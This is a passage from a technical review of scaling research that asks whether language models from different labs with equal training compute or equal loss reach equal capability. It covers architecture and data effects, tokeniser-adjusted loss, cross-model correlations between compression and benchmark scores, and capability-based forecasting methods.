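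These factors are all modest, and a factor that stays the same at every scale is easier to allow for than a saving that grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues found a growing saving when they compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The transformer's loss also fell faster with compute, with an exponent of 0.093 against the LSTM's 0.067. A transformer without its newer components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's.

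Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and estimated that all the changes they considered between 2012 and 2023 together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360, with most of the reduction coming from the transformer. That figure is very uncertain. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% gave values from 485 to 35,860, and the largest transformer in the scaling comparison had only about 29 million parameters.

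However, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to published results and found that changes in the scaling exponents had contributed very little to progress. Published results are a less direct test than controlled training runs, since newer models tend to be larger as well as better designed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding but suggests another explanation, that researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because budgets were growing. The pattern would then reflect what researchers were looking for.

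The dispute matters less for rival labs in 2023 and 2024, because none of them was building its main model from LSTMs. They also had access to much the same published research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and estimates that about half of them took no more compute to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Techniques that are published and take little compute to test should spread quickly. But the list can't include techniques that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept private, and a private technique whose advantage grew with scale could break the equal-compute prediction.

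### Training data

The effect of training data is harder to test than the effect of architecture, because models' losses are not comparable when each is measured on its own training text. Measuring them all on one common text gives an advantage to models whose training text resembles it. Researchers therefore usually compare data sets by benchmark scores, which also depend on how loss relates to capability, so the results below relate compute to capability rather than to loss alone.

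*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) set up a contest in which participants choose training data from the same 240 trillion tokens of raw web text, then train with the same code and the same compute. For models with 7 billion parameters trained on about 280 billion tokens, MMLU accuracy ranged from 35% to 44% depending only on details of the filter. That gap is wider than the one between Gopher and Chinchilla. The best filter was a simple classifier trained on well-chosen examples of good and bad text.

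Li and colleagues' final model answered 64% of MMLU correctly, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. This comparison exaggerates the value of the data. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, far beyond the compute-optimal amount for 8 billion parameters, because a small model is cheaper to run. Much of the extra compute therefore went toward keeping the model small, and the two training recipes also differed in other ways. Gundlach and colleagues read Li and colleagues' results at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP as showing that the new data set reduced the compute needed by a factor of about ten, while most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

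Data sets that gave better results in small models mostly did so in larger ones too, though the largest models tested were well below the size of GPT-4. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 data sets using models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each and 100 tokens per parameter. For about 80% of pairs of data sets, the one that gave better benchmark results at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. The remaining fifth includes some real reversals and some noise, because results from runs that differed only in their random starting point had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Li and colleagues likewise found a correlation of 0.84 between results at 400 million and 7 billion parameters, and 0.98 between 3 billion and 7 billion.

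In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with the combinations at equal compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 relative to the 2019 data, and the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7 relative to the 2019 recipe. The two effects were largely independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

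The factor of twelve covers six years, and labs competing at the same time are rarely that far apart. At the same average rate, a lab whose data was one year out of date would need about 1.5 times as much compute. The result also depends on the test, which consisted of ten fairly easy sets of questions in English. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the 2019 web pages, but might not have on a programming test. Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb poor text along with good.

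The amount of text matters as well as its quality. The Hoffmann formula assumes that every token is new, but a lab that runs short has to repeat its text or generate more. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, replaced the token count D in the formula with

D + η × D′

where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is what each is worth relative to a new one. In models of 14 to 600 million parameters, η fell as the extra tokens piled up, so that beyond some point more repetition added nothing. Their fitted constants imply that a 600-million-parameter model with 20 new tokens per parameter can gain at most the equivalent of about four more copies' worth of new text from repetition. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the extrapolated limit is about one and a half. A lab with less text will therefore reach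 a higher loss than a rival with the same compute, and the handicap grows with the model. Qin and colleagues also left the cost of writing the paraphrases out of training compute, so two labs with equal training budgets on paper may not have spent the same overall.

### Small and large differences in compute terms

The table gives the main results in the same unit. The figures come from different model sizes and tests, so only their rough order is meaningful.

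| Difference | Compute saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 | Gundlach and colleagues, small models |
| Ideal split instead of half the ideal size and twice the tokens | about 1.2 | refitted Hoffmann formula |
| One newer transformer component or optimiser | 1.1–1.9 | Gundlach and colleagues, small models |
| Four newer components together | 1.3–2.7 | Gundlach and colleagues, small models |
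| Mixture of experts | up to about 2 | earlier studies |
| Chinchilla's split instead of Gopher's | 2–3 | Hoffmann formula, both fits |
| Better instead of worse older web collection | up to about 3 | Li and colleagues, as read by Gundlach and colleagues |
| 2025 recipe instead of 2019 recipe | 3.7 | Patel and Han, 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Best filtered web text instead of older collections | about 10 | Li and colleagues, as read by Gundlach and colleagues |
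| 2025 data instead of 2019 data | 12 | Patel and Han, 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 8–29, growing with compute | Gundlach and colleagues, small models |

Under the refitted Hoffmann formula, at 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1.5-fold saving in compute lowers loss by about 0.007, a threefold saving by 0.017 and a tenfold saving by 0.03. Most of the choices where two competent transformer labs might have differed in 2023, such as a component, a schedule or a slightly wrong split of compute between parameters and data, have effects at the small end of this range. A lab could make up for any one of them with less than twice the compute.

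Data selection is the choice most likely to have separated such labs by a large factor, and outsiders know the least about it. Even Meta and Mistral AI, which let anyone download their models, have described their training text only in general terms.

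## Training experiments on whether equal loss gives equal capability

Researchers test whether equal loss gives equal capability by training models in different ways and comparing the task performance of those that reach the same loss.

### Models trained on the same text

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokeniser and architecture. The largest run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Gopher's training compute, and the smallest about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. They tested each model on 12 benchmarks roughly every 43 billion tokens during training. When they plotted score against loss, the points from all three models fell on a single curve for each benchmark.

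A small model needs far more text than a large one to reach a given loss, so this result covers very different splits of compute between model size and training text. But a checkpoint from the middle of a run has not had the full benefit of learning-rate decay. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens, and gave each its own learning-rate schedule. These models also fell largely on common curves.

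Du and colleagues also read results off published charts for Meta's first LLaMA models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters. In most of these results, models with the same loss performed about equally well. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model in roughly the first tenth of its training, when it did worse than smaller models with the same loss. The researchers could not determine why, but they suspect that smoothing in the published charts distorted the early points.

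The shape of the curve depends on the task. On eight of the benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese benchmark called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a school mathematics test. On these, all three models did no better than chance until their loss reached about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. Du and colleagues still found a threshold on MMLU and C-Eval when they scored the models by the probability they gave to the correct choice. That method gives credit for coming slightly closer to the right answer, unlike all-or-nothing scoring, which could create a threshold by itself.

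In principle, a threshold like this could make the equal-compute prediction fail. Two labs' models could have almost the same loss but fall on either side of it, so that only one did better than guessing. The difference in their scores would be small, though, because scores climb gradually as loss falls below 2.2. The leading models of 2024 were also far past this threshold on MMLU, where the four that Meta compared all scored at least 85%. Harder tasks may have thresholds at lower losses, and Du and colleagues conclude that not every ability can be predicted by extrapolating from weaker models. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokeniser.

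Repeating or paraphrasing the training text does not seem to change the relation between loss and capability much either. Qin and colleagues plotted their small models' average accuracy on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag, against loss on held-out text. The models fell on one curve whether they had trained on new, repeated or paraphrased text. Models this small score close to zero on harder benchmarks such as GSM8K and HumanEval, so Qin and colleagues used loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy, and again found a single curve.

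The paraphrases changed the data only mildly. A language model had rewritten the documents as tables, lists of questions and similar formats, but all the documents came from one collection. Averages over several benchmarks can also hide differences on individual ones.

### Which training choices change the relation

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues varied the training text as well. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, from their own models of up to about 420 million parameters and from models that other teams had published. For each one they measured the loss on general text and the loss on benchmark questions, counting only the correct answer in the second case. Within one training set-up, the two losses followed a shifted power law:

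L_task = E_task + K × (L_text − E_text)^κ

E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach on the general text and on the task. K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line, and each fall in the loss on text brings a proportional fall in the loss on the task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proposed this form after experiments with a single architecture and recipe.

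Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the training setup at a time, trained new models from scratch and checked whether they fell on the old curve. A change that only makes training more efficient moves a model further down the same curve. If the change affects how loss on text relates to loss on tasks, the new models fall on a different curve.

| What they changed | Options compared | Effect on the curve |
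|---|---|---|
| Training text | FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web pages), versions of the Pile | Large |
| Tokeniser | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | Small |
| Architecture | Llama and GPT (transformers), Mamba | Small |
| Model size | Different depths and widths | Negligible |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimiser settings | Two learning rates, two schedules, two values of weight decay | Negligible |

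Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly. The small effect of architecture is more surprising, because Mamba carries a running summary of the text so far, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier token.

One group of published models was an exception and did not follow the curves of otherwise similar models, possibly because they used the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which gradually adding layers during training changed how loss translated into accuracy. They tested only conventional training methods themselves, so a lab that trains its models unusually could get a different curve.

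If these results hold for large models, a better architecture or optimiser improves task performance only by lowering the loss a lab reaches with its compute. Better data can lower the loss and also improve task performance at a given loss. The evidence comes mainly from small models, and it concerns their loss on correct answers rather than their accuracy. Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on ARC Challenge, although their loss on its correct answers followed the curve closely.

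### Equal loss with different training text

Mayilvahanan and colleagues made a direct comparison that is relevant to rival labs. They trained Llama models with 417 million parameters on different collections of text and tested each one after about 8 billion tokens. The table gives each model's average loss on five general collections of text and its loss on the correct answers to five benchmarks. Lower is better for both.

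| | FineWeb-Edu | C4 | The Pile (uncopyrighted part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text, average | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.41 |
| ARC Easy | 5.73 | 6.25 | 5.96 |
| ARC Challenge | 5.26 | 5.63 | 5.55 |
| HellaSwag | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.26 |
| PIQA | 3.96 | 3.76 | 4.18 |
| MMLU | 2.24 | 5.33 | 4.46 |
| Benchmark average | 4.04 | 4.78 | 4.68 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, yet their benchmark averages differ by 0.74. The model trained on the Pile has a lower loss on general text than the FineWeb-Edu model but does worse on all five benchmarks.

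Most of the gap between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models comes from MMLU. Without it, their benchmark averages differ by only about 0.15, and the C4 model scores higher on HellaSwag and PIQA. Du and colleagues' small models still scored at chance on MMLU, so the large gap there may partly reflect how often each collection contains text that looks like exam questions, as well as differences in the models' knowledge.

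Architecture also mattered somewhat. A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a slightly higher loss on general text than the Llama model (3.63) but a lower benchmark average (3.88). That difference is about as large as the one between FineWeb-Edu and C4 when MMLU is excluded. On the other two collections, Llama and Mamba were within 0.03 of each other, so the rule that only data matters is a good approximation with some exceptions.

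Whether two models have equal loss also depends on the text used to measure it. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have equal loss only on average. On FineWeb-Edu text, the FineWeb-Edu model has a loss of 2.90 and the C4 model 3.29, while on C4 text the C4 model has a much lower loss than the FineWeb-Edu model.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, showed that the text used to measure loss can change which training data appears to give better models at equal loss. They reanalysed models from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, some trained on C4 and some on RedPajama, an open imitation of the data used to train Meta's first LLaMA models. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models did better than C4 models with equal loss on C4 text. When loss was instead measured on code in 100 programming languages,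 the C4 models did better at equal loss.

On HellaSwag, the models trained on C4 and those trained on RedPajama lay on the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on code, the C4 models scored much higher at the same loss, probably because RedPajama includes a good deal of code and C4 very little. A model trained on RedPajama can therefore predict code well without being any better at choosing a sensible continuation of a story.

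If two labs train on different data, we can't tell from equal loss on some shared text how their models compare on tasks. Each lab has its own curve relating loss to task performance, and more compute moves the lab along that curve. How much the curves differ depends on how much the data differ. Labs that start from the public web share much of their text, and differ more in how they filter it and what they add to it.

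Labs sometimes add text that resembles the tests to their training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* discloses that OpenAI included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pre-training data. Such text can change scores a lot while hardly affecting the average loss on general text, because it makes up such a small share of the training data.

Meta tried something similar during the last stage of pre-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that adding the training sets of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH. It made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Differences in specialised data may therefore cause smaller capability gaps between large models than between small ones, though this is one experiment on two mathematics benchmarks.

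### Equal loss on the same text with different results

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found differences between models with equal loss even when the training text was the same. They generated artificial text with a random grammar, a simple statistical process or an existing language model. Because they knew how the text was generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models to nearly that loss. Most of the models were an older type that fills in a missing token using the words on both sides.

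In three situations, models with practically the same loss gave different results on tasks:

- When training continued after the loss had stopped falling, accuracy kept rising.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on the three kinds of text.
- A training method that Liu, Xie and colleagues designed to harm task performance gave a loss of 3.206, against 3.204 for normal training, but accuracy on one task fell from 89.9% to 83.1%.

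Their explanation is that many parameter settings give the same loss, but some are flatter than others, meaning the loss hardly changes if the parameters shift a little. They proved, under certain assumptions, that the randomness of ordinary training pushes a model towards flatter settings once it has reached the minimum. Larger networks also have flatter settings available. In the experiments, models with flatter settings had better results. On the grammar text, their measure of curvature fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as model size increased, and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

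This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that size makes no difference at equal loss, but two differences between the experiments could account for it. Liu, Xie and colleagues' models were close to the lowest possible loss, which they say would take too much compute to reach on real text. They also trained a new classifier on each model's internal representations of text, whereas Du and colleagues scored the models' own answers. Two models that assign identical probabilities to every possible text must give the same answers, but a classifier trained on their internal representations can still do better with one model than with the other.

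The result may therefore matter more for post-training, which builds on a model's internal representations, than for the benchmark scores of base models. Liu, Xie and colleagues do cite two earlier findings that point to differences in more ordinary settings. Larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller models with similar loss, and a deep, narrow transformer did better than a shallow, wide one with the same loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied depth and width and saw no such effect, although they measured losses rather than accuracy.

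### Predictable scores and equal scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho's finding that only 39% of tasks improve predictably concerns a different problem. They took the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models and checked how many improved along a simple curve as the loss fell. On such a curve, the score is a straight-line function of some transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 tasks fitted well. On the others, scores fell as the models improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, varied too much to judge or showed no trend.

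The same test could show a different pattern depending on how it was run. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell irregularly in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in those of Magnusson and colleagues. One difference was the number of answers the models could choose from. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson and colleagues found no trend because their models' losses covered too narrow a range. Gadre and colleagues found a trend using models with a wider range of losses.

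The figure of 39% is mainly a problem for forecasting. Two labs' models can get equal scores at equal loss even on a task where the curve jumps or turns back, as long as they follow the same curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that models with the same pre-training loss tend to do equally well on tasks. Noisy tasks are a problem for comparisons as well as forecasts, because two models with the same loss may score differently by chance.

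Lourie and Cho returned to the question with other colleagues in their 2026 experiments on tuning. They argue that models trained on the same data to equal loss have equal capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities, and they call this the perplexity–capability correspondence. They base the claim largely on Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, so it is not independent support, but they also ran a test of their own. They trained transformers of 4 to 134 million parameters with two different placements of the normalisation layers, and plotted accuracy against loss on several tasks easy enough for such small models. Both designs followed the same trend.

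Lourie, Cho and colleagues also say that the correspondence between loss and capability no longer holds when the data changes, which they regard as perhaps the most important limit of their method. A researcher can use loss to choose between two architectures, but not between two data sets.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced much of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores. The calculation has three steps:

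1. The model gives a probability to the text of each answer. These probabilities are usually small, since the model could also have continued with many other texts.
2. The tester divides the probability of each answer by the total for all the listed answers, so that they add up to one.
3. The model gets the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability, and wrong otherwise.

Scaling makes the probability of the correct answer rise quite smoothly, but the score also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model is right. If one wrong answer gets 0.5, the model is wrong, even though the correct answer still has a probability of 0.4.

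Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of open models. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute. When the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of ARC Challenge questions. After the second step, that share fell to about 40%, and accuracy correlated with compute even less. They found the same pattern on most other benchmarks. For a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

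Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the score on some questions but not others, and these changes need not cancel out. Two labs' models could therefore have the same loss on the correct answers and still differ in accuracy. Du and colleagues and Qin and colleagues found that accuracy did match at equal loss among models trained on the same text, presumably because such models give high probability to similar wrong answers. There is less reason to expect this of models trained on different text.

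Other measures can track accuracy more closely than loss does. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicted the ARC Challenge accuracy of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from earlier points in its training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast from loss had a typical error of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for a forecast from a purpose-built proxy metric.

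### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

OpenAI and Meta avoided some of these problems in their forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3, but published only a few of the results.

OpenAI fitted GPT-4's loss with a power law plus a floor, L = aC^b + c, with b negative, and made the prediction shortly after the run had started. For HumanEval, it used the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a programming problem that succeed. Its formula was

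−average of log(pass rate) = αC^−k

with α and k as positive constants. If the left side is 1, a typical pass rate is about 37%. As compute grows, the left side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate rises towards 100%. Using the logarithm means that an improvement from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred counts as real progress, whereas in ordinary accuracy it would be almost invisible.

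The formula only works for pass rates above zero, so OpenAI included only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast therefore does not cover abilities that smaller models lack completely. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

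The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also describes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise given what the person knew at the time, even though the outcome suggests the opposite answer. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them.

For Llama 3, Meta fitted a straight line relating compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, and an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy.

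The close match on ARC Challenge is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4 had already answered 96.3% of those questions correctly, so a model that good is on the flat upper part of the S-shaped curve, where even a fairly large error in the predicted loss barely changes the predicted accuracy. A benchmark where the new model was expected to score about 50% would be a harder test of the method.

None of the small Llama 3 models was good enough to show the upper part of the curve, so for the second step Meta's team added Llama 2 models, which had a different data mixture and tokeniser. The forecast worked even though it treated both generations as following one curve. This is consistent with the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that data change the relation between loss on general text and loss on answers, because Meta's second step started from the loss on answers, which already included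 much of the effect of the data. Models from labs with different training text may therefore be easier to compare by loss on benchmark answers than by loss on general text.

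## Loss and benchmark scores across models from different organisations

The experiments described so far changed one part of training at a time. Finished models from different organisations differ in size, training text, tokeniser and architecture all at once, so comparing them is a rougher but more realistic test of whether loss tracks capability.

### Measuring loss across tokenisers

Loss per token is not comparable between models that cut text into different tokens. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters. One splits them into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 2.0, while the other splits them into 200 tokens and has an average loss of 2.5. The second model looks worse per token, but both give the whole text the same probability, because 250 × 2.0 and 200 × 2.5 both equal 500. The usual remedy is to divide the total by the number of characters, which does not depend on the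 tokeniser:

bits per character = −log₂(probability of the whole text) / number of characters

Both models then score about 0.72. The unit is the bit because a program can use a language model's predictions to compress a text, and this total is almost exactly the size of the compressed file in bits. Some researchers divide by the number of bytes instead of characters, which makes little difference for English.

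Dividing loss by characters or bytes does not completely remove the tokeniser's influence. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considered models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. These models are equally useless, but their bits per byte on English web text still varied with vocabulary size and were lowest at about 24,000 tokens. In trained models, changing the tokeniser mostly affected the number of bits needed to predict the form of an answer, which multiple-choice accuracy ignores. A small difference in bits per character between two labs' models may therefore mean little.

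### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public models from nine organisations, including Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Nineteen were general-purpose, nine specialised in code and three in mathematics. The study used only base models, because post-training adapts a model to questions and answers and makes it worse at predicting ordinary text.

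For each of three areas, they collected about 100 million characters or more of text from the second half of 2023, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They gave every model the same amount of preceding text, measured its bits per character, and compared the result with its average score on benchmarks in that area. The last column of the table gives the typical distance between a model's score and the best-fitting straight line.

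| Area | Text for measuring loss | Correlation with average score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Programming | Python code | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | −0.953 | 3.1 points |
| All three, averaged | All three | −0.93 | 3.1 points |

The correlations are negative because fewer bits mean better predictions. They are strong even though the models differ in many ways. Two models with unusual designs, the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral and the partly recurrent model Jamba, also fell close to the line in programming.

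The choice of text matters, as it did in the controlled experiments. Huang and colleagues found much weaker correlations when they compared mathematics scores with bits per character on web pages, or knowledge scores with bits per character on code. A single loss figure on general text would therefore have predicted these models' abilities less well.

### Why a strong correlation still leaves gaps between models

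These results seem to conflict with the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that training data changes the relation between loss and task performance. But a correlation depends on how widely the models vary, as well as on how closely they follow the line. For a straight-line fit with correlation r,

typical error = spread of scores × √(1 − r²)

where the spread is the standard deviation. With a correlation of −0.94, the typical error is still about 35% of the spread. In programming, average scores ran from 8.5 for Falcon 7B to 52.0 for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points, so the typical error of 4.0 points looks small. It is large compared with the gaps between similar models.

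Huang and colleagues' results include some pairs of models that match almost perfectly and others that differ a lot:

| Area | Models | Bits per character | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral 7B and Llama 65B | 0.443 and 0.441 | 35.0 and 34.9 |
| Knowledge | Qwen 72B and Llama 65B | 0.557 and 0.557 | 61.7 and 61.0 |
| Knowledge | Llama 2 13B and Yi 34B | 0.581 and 0.572 | 55.7 and 61.8 |
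| Mathematics | Llemma 7B and DeepSeek LLM 67B | 0.431 and 0.430 | 34.7 and 44.2 |
| Programming | CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.268 and 0.262 | 32.7 and 46.6 |

The first pair is good evidence for the link between loss and capability, because Llama 65B has about nine times as many parameters as Mistral 7B. The last pair is a clear exception, because the two models are 14 points apart, while a difference of 0.006 bits corresponds to only about one and a half points on the fitted line. Llemma 7B is a mathematics specialist, so it probably predicts mathematics papers better than its skill at solving problems would suggest.

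The ten models with between 0.25 and 0.29 bits per character on Python code had programming scores from 30 to 47. Within that group, the correlation between bits per character and score weakened from −0.94 to about −0.33. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined an even more uniform group of 85 models, which had the same number of layers and were trained on the same documents with different tokenisers. On four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte and score ranged from −0.30 to +0.02. These models were so similar that their scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as scores from repeated runs.

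The models near GPT-4's level were also similar to one another. If the errors around Huang and colleagues' overall line are normally distributed, the scores of two models with the same bits per character will differ by about 3.5 points on average. That is close to the full range of MMLU scores among the four leading models that Meta compared. Loss could explain why all four were far better than Llama 2, but it could not reliably predict their order.

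Some of the error may come from test questions or similar material in the training data. DeepSeek-Coder models scored consistently above the line, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the models' private training data resembled the benchmarks, though they could not check. They had more direct evidence for Alibaba's Qwen models, which predicted even the least predictable words in questions from two mathematics benchmarks suspiciously well. This suggests that the questions were in their training data.

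They therefore left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit. Including them would give a correlation of about −0.89 and a typical error of about 5 points. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to measure real ability, but anyone comparing published scores from different labs faces the larger error.

### Newer models and the shape of the relation

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tried the same method on newer code models and at first found no clear correlation, partly because base models often fail to give answers in the format a benchmark requires. StarCoder2 3B, for example, gave 136 empty answers on one programming benchmark.

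To correct for this, they trained each model briefly on the same 4,995 examples of properly formatted answers, which reduced StarCoder2's empty answers to one. They also widened the test from writing Python to repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several languages. With these changes, the correlation was −0.956, but between bits per character and the logarithm of the score:

log(score) = a − b × (bits per character)

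On this curve, equal falls in bits multiply the score by the same factor, so the gain in points grows as models improve. The curve must eventually flatten, because no score can exceed 100%. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. They report an error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line, but the two errors may be in different units, because the team took logarithms of the scores before fitting.

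The shape of the curve does not matter if two models have exactly equal loss. If their losses differ slightly, a curve that steepens as models improve would produce a larger score gap between two strong models than between two weak ones. Xuyang and colleagues also say the fit is still too loose to calculate a model's score from its bits per character.

The relation between loss and benchmark scores still holds for current open models. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 base models on news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code collected in July 2026. Models that compressed technical text better also tended to do better on MMLU. Compression improved with model size along a power law with a floor, much like loss in scaling experiments.

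Their results also show that two models with the same average compression can differ by type of text. OLMo 3 32B and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B both compressed the text to 6.79% of its original size on average, but OLMo did better on all five kinds of scientific paper and much worse on encyclopedia articles in languages other than English. There is little reason to expect these two models to do equally well on an English science test.

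### Capability scores in place of loss

Ruan and colleagues estimated capability from benchmark results and related it directly to training compute, so they did not need loss figures. They used 77 base models from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes with a similar recipe) and eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

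Their method starts from the idea that a few underlying abilities account for most benchmark results. Each model has a short list of capability scores, S, and three equations connect it to everything else:

result on benchmark i ≈ γ_i · S

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

score on a new task ≈ σ(β · S + α)

In the first equation, γ_i is a set of weights for how much benchmark i depends on each ability. The second equation is a straight line, fitted to each family f, that relates capability to the logarithm of training compute. In the third, σ is an S-shaped curve, and the constants β and α depend on the task but are the same for all families.

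Ruan and colleagues calculated the capability scores using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together the three explained about 97%.

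Within families, straight lines explained over 90% of the variation in the first component. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a family usually has only three to five models and a straight line will fit a few steadily rising points well. The lines also differed between families, so models trained with equal compute could have quite different capability scores.

The third equation, which is the same for every family, held up well in tests. Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and used it to predict the results of 30 larger ones. The tasks included some on which weak models score barely above chance, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Capability scores gave much more accurate predictions than compute alone. In May 2024 they also published predictions for future models, which proved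 accurate for later releases including Llama 3.1 405B.

They similarly predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of how well models act as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The equation, fitted only to weaker models, accurately predicted these results from GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute, so this supports only a link between different measures of capability, and is not evidence that GPT-4 followed the same relation between compute and capability as its rivals.

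To compare families in a common unit, Ruan and colleagues calculated how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model on a task:

log(equivalent compute) = (β · S + α − b) / w

Here w and b are the slope and intercept of the line for Llama 2 models on that task. The result is a form of effective compute, with Llama 2's recipe as the standard. But when two families have different slopes, their relative efficiency changes with the amount of compute, so a family that is ahead at one level can fall behind at another.

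### A fixed efficiency for each family

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, proposed a simpler model in which families differ only in their starting level. For family i and skill k, with s parameters and t training tokens, it is

skill = α_ik + β_k1 log s + β_k2 log t + β_k3 (log s)(log t)

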